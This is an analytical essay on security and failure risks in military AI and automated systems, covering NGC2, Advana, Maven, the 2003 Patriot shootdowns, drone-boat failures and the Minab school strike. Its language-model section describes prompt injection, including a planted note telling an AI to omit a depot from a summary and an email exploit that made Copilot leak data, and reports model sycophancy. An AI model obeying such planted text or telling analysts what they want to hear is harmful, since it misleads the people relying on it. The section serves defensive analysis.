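Leonel Garciga, the army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the programme office and the supplier to sort the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place". The headline *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) goes further than his statement, because a mitigation may limit the harm from a flaw without removing it.

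An administrator can fix some of the flaws Chiulli listed within days, by removing an application or switching on logging. Restricting data by clearance and task takes longer, because someone has to label the records and define what each role may see. In mid-October 2025 Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the army's networks, was still asking how to "tag, and label that data", according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. He wanted attribute-based access control, in which software checks the labels on a record against the user's role and clearance at each request.

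### What later NGC2 tests showed

By December 2025 the 4th Infantry Division was meeting 11 of 13 critical objectives in a test of the prototype, according to The Washington Times (2025). One cannot tell from that score whether an intruder could have got in. Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anduril ran the system with more than 2,500 devices and 40 applications under simulated cyber and electronic attack. Neither the company nor the army appears to have published how many of the simulated attacks succeeded.

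The best evidence of improvement comes from the July 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin, California. By then NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials told reporters that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review, which directly addresses one of Chiulli's complaints. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that during recent testing, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had tampered with it.

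The isolation of the application is more persuasive than the list of procedures because it describes something that happened. But this is the officials' own account, and they did not disclose what the investigators found. If the alarm was false, the monitor cut soldiers off from a working application during a simulated war.

Ordinary faults also caused trouble. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on four days at the exercise, describes overheating hardware, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that did not show all the data soldiers needed. Some soldiers kept whiteboard maps, mainly because they were still learning to use the tablets. The whiteboards gave them the kind of fallback that Schneider recommends, though apparently nobody had planned this.

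The tablets also show why security controls have to suit their users. An earlier version made troops type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to provide a single login with further checks in the background. Soldiers are less likely to share or write down a password they rarely type, but a tablet that stays logged in is more useful to whoever captures it.

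The army decided to expand the system anyway. On 30 September 2026 it gave Anduril a contract worth up to 1.8 billion dollars over five years, and in October it awarded nine companies a total of 93.6 million dollars to build more applications, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026). Dan Driscoll, a former army secretary, has argued that the greater danger is "not moving fast enough". He may be right about the war as a whole, but an army can't weigh that danger against the security risk unless someone measures the risk. No independent security test of NGC2 appears to be public, so the most detailed public account of its weaknesses is still a memo more than a year old.

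### Unchecked data feeds

A platform also needs controls on incoming data. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined these controls on Advana, which gathers data on logistics, readiness and finance from 437 source systems. The CDAO, which also runs Maven, is responsible for Advana. The audit covered the 387 systems that do not handle finance. For 78 of them, the CDAO had no agreement setting out who was responsible for security and accuracy.

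Twenty-nine people could change the settings of these connections or affect how the data was processed. The access forms for 26 of them did not justify that power. Five forms supported only ordinary access, 23 lacked a required signature, and 14 belonged to contractors whose access dates had expired, one as early as May 2019.

The CDAO also had no general check that incoming data was complete and in a valid format, and it did not automatically alert the owner of a source system when a transfer failed. If a feed of ammunition stock data stopped, a planner could unknowingly keep reading last month's figures.

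The auditors documented a vulnerability but no serious harm from it. They did not check whether the data in Advana was wrong, and some of the contractors may still have needed their access. In the three systems the auditors studied closely, users had written their own checks. Staff could name only a few cases in which senior leaders routinely relied on Advana's non-financial data.

Even so, the case fits the claim that such weaknesses come from choices. No enemy was involved, comparing forms was enough to find the problem, and the CDAO already ran validation checks on its financial feeds. Its officials said they had not thought the federal security standard applied to such a large and complicated system, and also blamed staff shortages and turnover.

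The Pentagon official who responded for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would not commit to putting the 78 missing agreements in place, because the office was trying to reduce the number of systems that needed one. He also objected that more than 10,000 users could manage connections, which was too many to review. The auditors replied that they had asked only about the small group with security powers. When they published their report, 10 of their 12 recommendations were unresolved.

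### Maven as a shared platform

Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, the Pentagon's AI chief told Defense One. The Marine Corps used to restrict it to selected units on SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information, but in 2026 opened it to all units, including the reserve, on any network the user is already authorised to use. About 5,500 Marines used it in one month that summer, and a Maven application has replaced the manual procedure for situation reports, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, which relays a Defense News story.

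One reason to connect military systems through a shared hub is that it makes them easier to maintain. If ten systems all exchange data directly, they need 45 links (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and each link can have its own format, passwords and faults. A hub reduces that to ten links. Engineers can repair a flaw once, and when an analyst corrects a building's location, everyone gets the correction. Anduril makes the same argument for NGC2, saying that a common data layer lets the army add a sensor or weapon without rebuilding the underlying system.

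An error in a shared record also reaches everyone who uses it at once. A planner who finds the same location in the intelligence and logistics applications may take this as confirmation, but if both applications read the same record, their agreement doesn't show that the location is correct. This is a common-cause failure. Badly connected systems with separate records might have exposed the error by disagreeing.

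The same logic applies to breakdowns. Suppose that ten old systems are each down 2 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and that the shared platform is down 1 per cent of the time. The average user is better off with the platform, because it is down half as often. At least one of the old systems is down 18 per cent of the time, but all ten are almost never down together. When the platform is down, for a total of between three and four days a year, everybody stops work, and an enemy who can cause the failure will choose when it happens.

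This comparison overstates the independence of the old systems, which often shared networks, power and passwords. For ten months the army tested two versions of NGC2, Anduril's with one division and Lockheed Martin's with another, before choosing Anduril in June 2026 to lead a single data layer, as MeriTalk's *Army Taps Anduril to Lead Data Layer for NGC2* reports. Keeping both would have cost more and made it harder to share data, but a flaw in one would not necessarily have existed in the other, and the army would have depended less on one supplier.

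A cheaper protection is to keep copies of the data on computers that travel with the units, so that the units can keep working when a link fails. But copying spreads corrupted records as well as correct ones. To guard against corruption, a force also needs older, dated copies that nobody can overwrite through the platform.

### What language models add

Officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At one minute a page, reading them would take 12,500 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If a language model summarises even a small part of that material, most of the originals will go unread, and staff will depend on what the model includes and leaves out.

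A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. The text can be fluent whether or not any document supports it, which is why models invent facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests make this worse by giving no credit for "I don't know", so developers end up rewarding guesses.

In September 2025, OpenAI used two of its own models to show that accuracy scores can hide large differences in error rates. On a set of hard factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 52 per cent. A buyer who compared only the accuracy scores would have chosen o4-mini, which made almost three times as many errors. The models had to answer from memory,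 so these rates do not carry over to summaries of documents that a user supplies.

Models also tend to agree with the user, partly because they are trained on human ratings and people rate agreement highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, and that participants trusted the flattering answers more. The study concerned personal advice, and nobody appears to have published a similar measurement for intelligence work. An analyst who asks for evidence that a building is a command post shows which answer is welcome, so the model may be more likely to give that answer than if the analyst had asked what the building is used for.

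The third problem matters most for security. In an ordinary database, programmers can separate commands from data, so that the software never executes text in a stored report. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Training makes it more likely to follow the operator's instructions but does not firmly separate them from the rest, so text planted in a document can still redirect the model. This is called prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that developers may never be able to eliminate the problem and should design systems to limit the damage.

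A captured phone might contain a note instructing any AI assistant to leave a certain depot out of its summary. If the model processing the phone's contents only writes summaries, the note may produce a misleading one. If the model is an agent, which can use tools to search databases, edit records or send messages, the note can do more harm by causing actions that no user requested.

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a test of such attacks. Attackers succeeded about 5 per cent of the time with one attempt, about a third of the time with ten, and nearly two-thirds of the time with a hundred. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were more vulnerable. If every attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance, a hundred would almost always succeed, so some of the tasks evidently resisted repeated attempts. The results for many attempts matter because an enemy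 who expects to lose phones and hard drives can plant hundreds of notes at almost no cost. Newer models may do better, and no comparable test of Maven appears to be public.

### Limiting the damage

Least privilege, the rule that each user and program gets only the access its task requires, limits what a fooled model can do but doesn't make the model harder to fool. In an early test, reported in *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose the tools it needed before it read any outside data, and blocked the rest. The share of attacks that succeeded fell to 7.5 per cent. The method doesn't help when the tools a task requires are also sufficient for the attack, as they were in 17 per cent of the test cases. It also fails when an agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need, as in an investigation where each document leads to another.

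Read-only access is a stricter form of the same rule. An agent that can search the target database but not write to it cannot change a target's coordinates, but it can still leak information. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A single incoming email could make the assistant send internal data to an outsider without the user clicking anything, and the attack did not require permission to edit files. Microsoft repaired the flaw and said that it knew of no affected customers. Read-only access also does not prevent an agent from leaving the depot out of a summary.

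Separating networks makes leaks of this kind much harder, because stolen data has no easy way out of a network with no route to the internet. Separation protects less against planted instructions, because intelligence staff deliberately bring captured documents and intercepted messages onto secret networks, along with any instructions planted in them. The Marine Corps has limited each Maven user to networks they were already allowed to use, so its expansion of Maven does not in itself weaken the separation. The expansion does add accounts that someone has to manage and close, which the CDAO was failing to do on Advana.

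Logging would have met Chiulli's complaint that nobody could see what users were doing, but only if someone had examined the logs. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* covers a test that CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, described in 2024. CISA's team broke into another federal agency and stayed for five months before telling the defenders. The breached agency had not collected, kept or analysed its logs effectively, and its defenders relied too heavily on recognising known attacks. CISA recommended watching for unusual behaviour and listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. The monitor that isolated an NGC2 application seems to work by watching for unusual behaviour.

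Language models need more detailed logging than people do. If an attacker plants a note that redirects an agent, an ordinary access log may show only that an analyst's account opened files the analyst was allowed to open. To find the cause, an investigator also needs a record of which documents the model had read and what it did with its tools after each one.

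## Automatic modes, speed and failures that spread

Whether anyone can stop an error before it kills somebody depends largely on the system's operating mode and how much time the crew has. Depending on the mode, a weapon can recommend an attack and wait for approval, attack unless a person stops it, or attack with nobody able to step in.

Whether a weapon waits for approval or attacks unless stopped matters little when an alert crew has time to check the target, but it matters a great deal when time runs out. Suppose an air-defence battery detects an object that will reach it in 60 seconds. The radar takes 10 seconds to classify the object as a missile, and the interceptor needs 25 seconds to fly out, so the crew has 25 seconds to decide. Asking headquarters whether a friendly aircraft is nearby takes 40 seconds. If the battery waits for approval, it does not fire and a real missile hits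 it, but if it fires unless stopped, it shoots down a friendly aircraft that the radar has misclassified. Whoever set the default chose between these errors in advance. A data link that got the crew an answer in 10 seconds could prevent both.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile battery, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator halts the engagement. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, examined both cases and published a short summary of a classified report. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account by John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked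 on the Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the army's study of what went wrong.

The battery that hit the Tornado classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Patriot units had orders to shoot at ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, partly blamed the classification rules. The programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them very broad. The Tornado met them as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The board thought the rules should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

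Identification equipment should have revealed the mistake. A battery sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. The Tornado's did not, probably because of a fault its crew could not see. The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV, the encrypted version of this system, performed very poorly throughout the campaign, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had made sure it was properly fixed.

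Other units might have recognised the aircraft, but the links between Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships were inadequate. The Defense Science Board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone". The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their battery was still waiting for its communications equipment and reached its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio, according to the British inquiry.

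After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer coordinating the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he wanted only to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile, which carries its own radar seeker for the final approach, searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

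An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crews had done what the army trained them to do, which was to trust the system. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be in the way. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using that mode. It changed its mind because of Patriot's success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, though Hawley notes that critics dispute that success. The army then cut training and crew experience. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone has the power to stop it.

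Hawley is not neutral, since he had warned the army about automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the Defense Science Board also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training that taught crews to trust it, were poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. The weakness therefore existed before the war, and people inside the army knew of it. It is less clear whether there was a workable alternative. The board recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft, but accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a high degree of automation.

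### Rare errors and millions of chances

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units in the campaign. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. Suppose the true figure was two million and the chance of wrongly firing on a friendly aircraft was one in a million each time. The expected number of errors is the product of the two:

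2,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2

If the observations are independent, the chance of at least one such error is about 86 per cent. Making the system ten times more reliable lowers that chance to about 18 per cent. Proving reliability in advance is hard, because a tester would need about three million observations without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below one in a million.

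Real observations are not independent. An aircraft with a broken transponder looks suspicious to every battery it passes, so errors cluster around particular faults and flight paths. A force can therefore reduce the number of chances for an error without changing the software by keeping returning aircraft away from the batteries.

Patriot's record can look excellent or alarming, depending on whether it is judged by the missiles it faced or by all its engagements. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none did any damage, but two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. As with the launcher detector, real targets were so scarce that even a tiny error rate meant a large share of the shots were mistakes.

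### The Vincennes and the limits of human control

The Patriot crews accepted wrong information from their equipment, whereas the crew of the USS Vincennes, fifteen years earlier, misread data that were largely right and mistook a climbing airliner for a descending military aircraft. The captain himself gave the order to fire, about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off. He had several times as long to decide as the Patriot crew had with the Tornado, though he was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The navy's investigators called the crew's error "scenario fulfilment", meaning that people who expect an attack interpret ambiguous information as signs of one.

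Requiring a person to authorise every shot might have saved the F/A-18, but it would have changed nothing on the Vincennes, where a person did authorise the shot. The crews in both cases lacked a quick way to check their beliefs about the aircraft against separate evidence. The Patriot crews needed a working link to other radars, and the Vincennes crew needed a display that showed whether the aircraft was climbing.

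### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He classified systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving people little chance to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow expected that in systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, small faults would eventually combine into serious accidents. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

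The loss of the F/A-18 closely fits Perrow's description. Radar interference, launchers on standby, an ambiguous order and a missile with its own seeker were each tolerable alone, but in automatic mode they combined too quickly for anyone to understand what was happening. Commanders had put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, which meant that an order to get ready became, in effect, an order to fire. Perrow warned that added safety devices can contribute to accidents this way because they are also parts that interact.

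Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, disputed the pessimism of his theory. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast but have few serious accidents. They attributed this to constant practice, overlapping checks, open reporting of small errors and letting the person with the relevant knowledge decide. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor can halt a landing. They called such bodies high-reliability organisations. Hawley thinks the army should learn from them, but says Patriot units did not qualify in 2003 and still did not in 2017. He also observes that several high-reliability organisations had to build subcultures at odds with their parent organisations, which makes the model hard to impose from above.

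Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because no accidental nuclear war had occurred. But Sagan found many dangerous incidents behind this apparently safe record. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to stop them on the runway. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow overall, partly because organisations that fear blame hide the near misses they could learn from.

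Both theories are hard to refute. An accident seems to confirm Perrow's, while a believer in high reliability can say that the organisation was not reliable enough. Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), argues that both overlook how armed forces buy and develop software. His cases include the Patriot, the Vincennes and the destroyer USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Ding's explanation fits the Patriot well, since the army took its automatic mode from a system designed for different conditions in the air.

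Even if Perrow is right and designers cannot foresee every combination of faults, they can still decide how quickly one fault leads to the next.

### When automated systems react to each other

In the third friendly-fire incident involving the Patriot in Iraq, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Patriot crews were on guard against missiles that hunt radars, and pilots were on guard against radars that guide missiles, so each side's normal behaviour could look like an attack to the other. A person still made the decision to fire from the aircraft. If software had made the decisions on both sides, each system could have classified the other's response as hostile.

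Such an exchange escalates if each response is stronger than the last and dies out if each is weaker. If the software on each side answers the other's last move with one that is 20 per cent stronger, the response after ten moves is about six times as strong as the first. If each answer is 20 per cent weaker, the response after ten moves is only about a tenth as strong. At five seconds per move, either sequence takes 50 seconds. At ten minutes per move, it takes 100 minutes, long enough for officers to notice and telephone someone. Slowing the exchange gives people time to intervene, but it does not by itself make the responses weaker.

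The usual comparison is with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to a report by two US financial regulators, one firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, at a pace tied to trading volume but regardless of price. High-speed traders' algorithms bought the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the selling algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second period the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Some market specialists dispute how much the large sale mattered. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders, which US prosecutors said had contributed to the crash.

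The comparison holds for the feedback between programs that different organisations wrote and never tested together. Decoys are the military equivalent of the fake orders, because an enemy can use them to provoke a defensive system into responding. But the exchanges could stop all trading at once and later cancel the most extreme trades. Nobody has that power over opposing armed forces, and nobody can cancel a missile strike. In other ways, war is less prone to runaway feedback than a market. Missiles and boats take minutes or hours to arrive, and a battery runs out of ammunition, whereas an algorithm can trade thousands of times a second. The danger is greatest for actions that are quick and easy to repeat, such as jamming, cyber operations and launches by defensive batteries. No public account describes two opposing automated weapon systems driving each other into a battle, so this remains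 a plausible risk rather than an observed one.

### Pauses and rate limits

The five-second pause worked in 2010 because traders could use it to reassess prices. The British inquiry judged that if the Patriot crew had held its fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short delay might have been enough, without better equipment. The standby rule introduced such a delay but failed because, in automatic mode, readying a launcher also released it to fire. Separate commands for readying a launcher and releasing it to fire would have removed that ambiguity.

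After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, and Hawley writes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended. A pause therefore helps only if new information can reach the crew before the threat does.

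A rate limit caps how many automatic attacks a system can make in a given time. It would not have saved either aircraft, because a single engagement destroyed each one. It would help if interference created a dozen false tracks and the battery began shooting at all of them. But it would also weaken the defense against a real mass attack. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute and the battery may fire at only four, eight get through. An enemy that learns the limit will send at least five missiles.

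Commanders can reduce this conflict by matching the mode to the situation. A battery could fire automatically during a heavy missile attack and require approval when many friendly aircraft are nearby. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles in Iraq at about 4,000 to one, which is a strong reason to require approval. But changing modes can also cause errors, as the F/A-18 case showed, unless every operator can see which mode is active and what the next command will do.

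### When stopping is the failure

An automatic stop, the obvious response to a fault in most machines, can create a hazard of its own. In May 2025, 30 drone boats that the US Navy was trying to launch rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) broke the story, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* reproduces the passage. The boats ran Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril, the company that leads the army's NGC2 programme. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that, without an immediate correction, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

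Accounts of the number differ. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* says that "over a dozen" boats idled. Even so, the boats almost certainly stopped for a shared reason, which makes this a common-cause failure. If each of 30 boats had an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping, the chance of 13 or more stopping together would be less than one in a billion. Buying more boats with the same software and settings would not have protected the fleet.

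Anduril replied that the press had picked out a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests and stripped them of context. Developers do test prototypes to find faults, and nobody was reported hurt. But the number of successful tests does little to show how serious the risk is from a fault that stops many boats at once. Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet*, a newsletter by a writer with military experience, accepts test failures as normal but objects to companies that advertise their products as ready for battle while excusing faults as growing pains.

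In another test, in July 2025, a drone boat stalled off California, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat from a different maker struck it and vaulted over its deck. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project*, which carries the Reuters investigation, also describes an accident a few weeks earlier, in which a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them.

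A stopped boat can wait for a tow in peacetime, but in combat it is an easy target. An enemy that discovers what makes these boats stop can disable a whole group without firing. Designers can choose other fallback modes, each with its own drawback.

| Fallback mode | When it suits | How it can fail in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the engine | People or other vessels are close by | The boat drifts, blocks others and makes an easy target |
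| Hold position | The boat still knows where it is | It stays in view of the enemy and uses up fuel |
| Return to the launch point | Navigation works and the route is clear | Jamming ends the mission, or the boat leads the enemy to its base |
| Continue the last valid order | The order is recent and the situation stable | Commanders cannot recall the boat if the situation changes |
| Hand control to a remote operator | Only a few boats fail at once | The enemy jams the link, or too many boats need help |

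Handing control to a person can be too slow when many boats need help at once. If recovering one boat takes three minutes, a single operator needs an hour and a half to recover 30. A mixed rule would spread the risk. Boats could stop if still in harbour, hold position in open water and withdraw under fire. Some could also run different software so that one fault does not immobilise the whole group. But each extra rule gives the boats another way to choose the wrong mode, so the navy would have to test the changes between modes as well as the modes themselves.

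The technology has since advanced. In the 2026 RIMPAC naval exercise, drone boats running Lattice struck the retired warship USS Peleliu, according to Sandboxx (2026). The boats can evidently complete an attack on a ship that does not shoot back or jam their signals. According to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*, Anduril and the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai reported that a three-and-a-half-hour demonstration near Long Beach included emergency responses to system failures and coordinated operations by several vessels. That is closer to the test needed after the 2025 failure, but control stations on shore monitored the demonstration in real time, and the only account comes from the firms that sell the technology. In a more demanding trial, testers would send conflicting orders to a large group of boats, cut their links and count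 how many could continue the mission.

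## Out-of-date target records and the Minab school strike

Unlike 30 drone boats idling at once, an out-of-date target record gives no visible sign that something is wrong, because software handles it exactly as it handles a correct one. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US records still listed the school as a naval facility.

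### How a building gets onto a strike list

A target database is the official record of sites and their military function, from which staff build strike lists. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the American database, which has a "basic encyclopedia" entry for each target, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*. Specialised analysts designate a building as a target years before any war, with several layers of oversight. A former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that the entry may then go unexamined until a commander considers a strike.

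*When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab case, notes that US doctrine then requires the command's staff to check the inherited label against current intelligence. Reviewers also look at planned targets 24 to 48 hours before an attack, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images.

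These reviews are less independent than they seem because they rely on the same target record. If the record says a building houses a naval unit, a lawyer considers whether a naval unit is a lawful target, and a weaponeer works out which missile would destroy it. Neither will discover that the building is a school unless someone rechecks the evidence behind the record.

Even the no-strike list adds little protection, because the DIA's database is the national source for both target lists and no-strike lists. Bloomberg reported this in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), citing a non-public Pentagon doctrine. If nobody records that a barracks has become a school, the building stays on the target list and never reaches the no-strike list, which is a common-cause failure.

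### Why faster processing does not make an old record true

In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), also from Bloomberg, reports that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes before the attack on Iran, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The software saves time on sorting and ranking targets and matching them with weapons, but finding out what a building is today takes a new image or another recent source, and a person or program to interpret it.

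Suppose, with invented numbers, that a command's analysts can check 100 records a day against new evidence, and that 2 per cent of all records are wrong. If staff need a day to list 100 targets, the analysts can check every one. If software lets staff list 1,000 targets in a day, the analysts can still check only 100. Even if they catch every error in those 100, about 18 of the other 900 records will be wrong.

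The software doesn't create those errors, and a commander could use the hours it saves for more checking. Before the Iran campaign, the military instead used that time to prepare a bigger opening attack. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). According to Bloomberg, commercial images suggest the walls were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.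 The strike did not result from enemy deception.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, and the analyst's note never reached commanders. Over the following years others reviewed the building several times without updating the database, people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg.

Accounts differ on how much the analyst understood. Bloomberg mentions only "changes", while a US official said in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The difference affects who is at fault, because a remark about a new wall would need following up, whereas a remark that the building was a school should have been enough to take the building off the list.

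The DIA's Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is meant to automate more of the work but is years late. Both systems are now in use, and doctrine revised in April 2026, after the strike, still treats MIDB as the authoritative one. The delay probably mattered less than the missing link, because MARS would have contained the same error if the DIA had copied the old label into it without the analyst's remark.

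The Pentagon had dealt with out-of-date records before. In the mid-2010s, some of its targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update it by hand. Starting in 2017, it updated its records on several thousand North Korean targets, which took more than a year and required extra satellite coverage. A command can update its records, but it has to start long before a war. It also needs enough staff, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said he could barely fill targeting jobs in 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

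### The warnings, the optional check and the first day

Before the war, analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and did not finish the rest. Much of the intelligence on the opening targets, including the base beside the school, was more than ten years old. The target-development platform displayed alerts for officers to verify such records again, but commanders disregarded them. This account comes from three people who spoke to CNN, whose July report Aydogan (2026) summarises in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Two of CNN's sources said commanders disregarded the alerts for "expediency", according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

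The commander could also have ordered target vetting, a review of the intelligence behind each target, including new images and any disagreement about what the site is. Doctrine makes this review optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command did vet targets before the war, but The Decoder notes that nobody has established whether it used this procedure. If it did, its reviewers missed the school.

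American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers had assessed the list over the preceding days, according to The New Indian Express, so the strike rate is a poor measure of how long anyone spent on each target.

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 that morning. Teachers in Minab telephoned parents to collect their children, and at 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. The missiles struck the school sometime between 10.00 and 10.45. The Associated Press found that boys and girls studied there in separate rooms, though early reports described it as a girls' school. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. Just Security counts three, and the Associated Press could not establish the number.

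Counts of the dead range from 156 to nearly 200:

- The prosecutor in Minab reported 156 dead, including 120 pupils, a figure that United Nations investigators cited, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*, a Vietnamese report.
- Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has named 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168.
- Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).
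- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN.
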